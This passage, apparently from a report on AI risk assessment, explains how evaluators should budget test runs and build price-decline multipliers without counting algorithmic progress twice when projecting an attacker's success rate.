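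For an attacker with a single target, the tester should therefore make at least a few runs at the full projected budget. At the illustration's $1,000 per attempt, ten runs would cost $10,000, far less than repeating the whole evaluation at that budget. Budgets of this size can matter. AISI reports that a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens on MirrorCode, a test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, and made progress that earlier models could not.

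### Counting the same improvement twice

Assessors often add a safety margin for progress after release. They can count the same improvement twice if their rate of price decline already includes it.

The 5.3-fold annual decline on GPQA Diamond is the product of about 1.4 for hardware, 1.2 for competition and 3.2 for better algorithms. An assessor who uses 5.3 for g and then, to be safe, multiplies by another 3.2 a year for better algorithms counts them twice. This error raises the annual factor to 17 and the two-year multiplier from 28 to almost 290. On the illustrative curve, it raises the attacker's success rate from 31% to 49%.

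The mistake is easy to make when different people choose the two numbers. An economist might supply the price trend while a security specialist adds the margin for algorithms. A developer's safety thresholds might include another allowance for progress that neither knows about.

Building the multiplier from its parts makes the mistake easier to see. For an open-weight model, the assessor could start with a factor of 1.5 a year for hardware. If better serving software also cut the cost of running the same model by a factor of 1.4 each year, the combined rate would be 2.1 a year, and the two-year multiplier would be about 4.4. The assessor would use a separate factor, with an upper limit, for falling markups and leave out algorithmic gains that require a new model.

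After a model's release, someone may write better agent software that helps it plan, use tools or recover from mistakes. The price per token doesn't change, but the model can do more with each token, so the assessor should apply a margin for better agent software to the capability curve and leave g unchanged. If the new software let the model do as much with 1 million tokens as it previously did with 2 million, the effect would equal one doubling of the budget, or about 5.4 points in the illustration.
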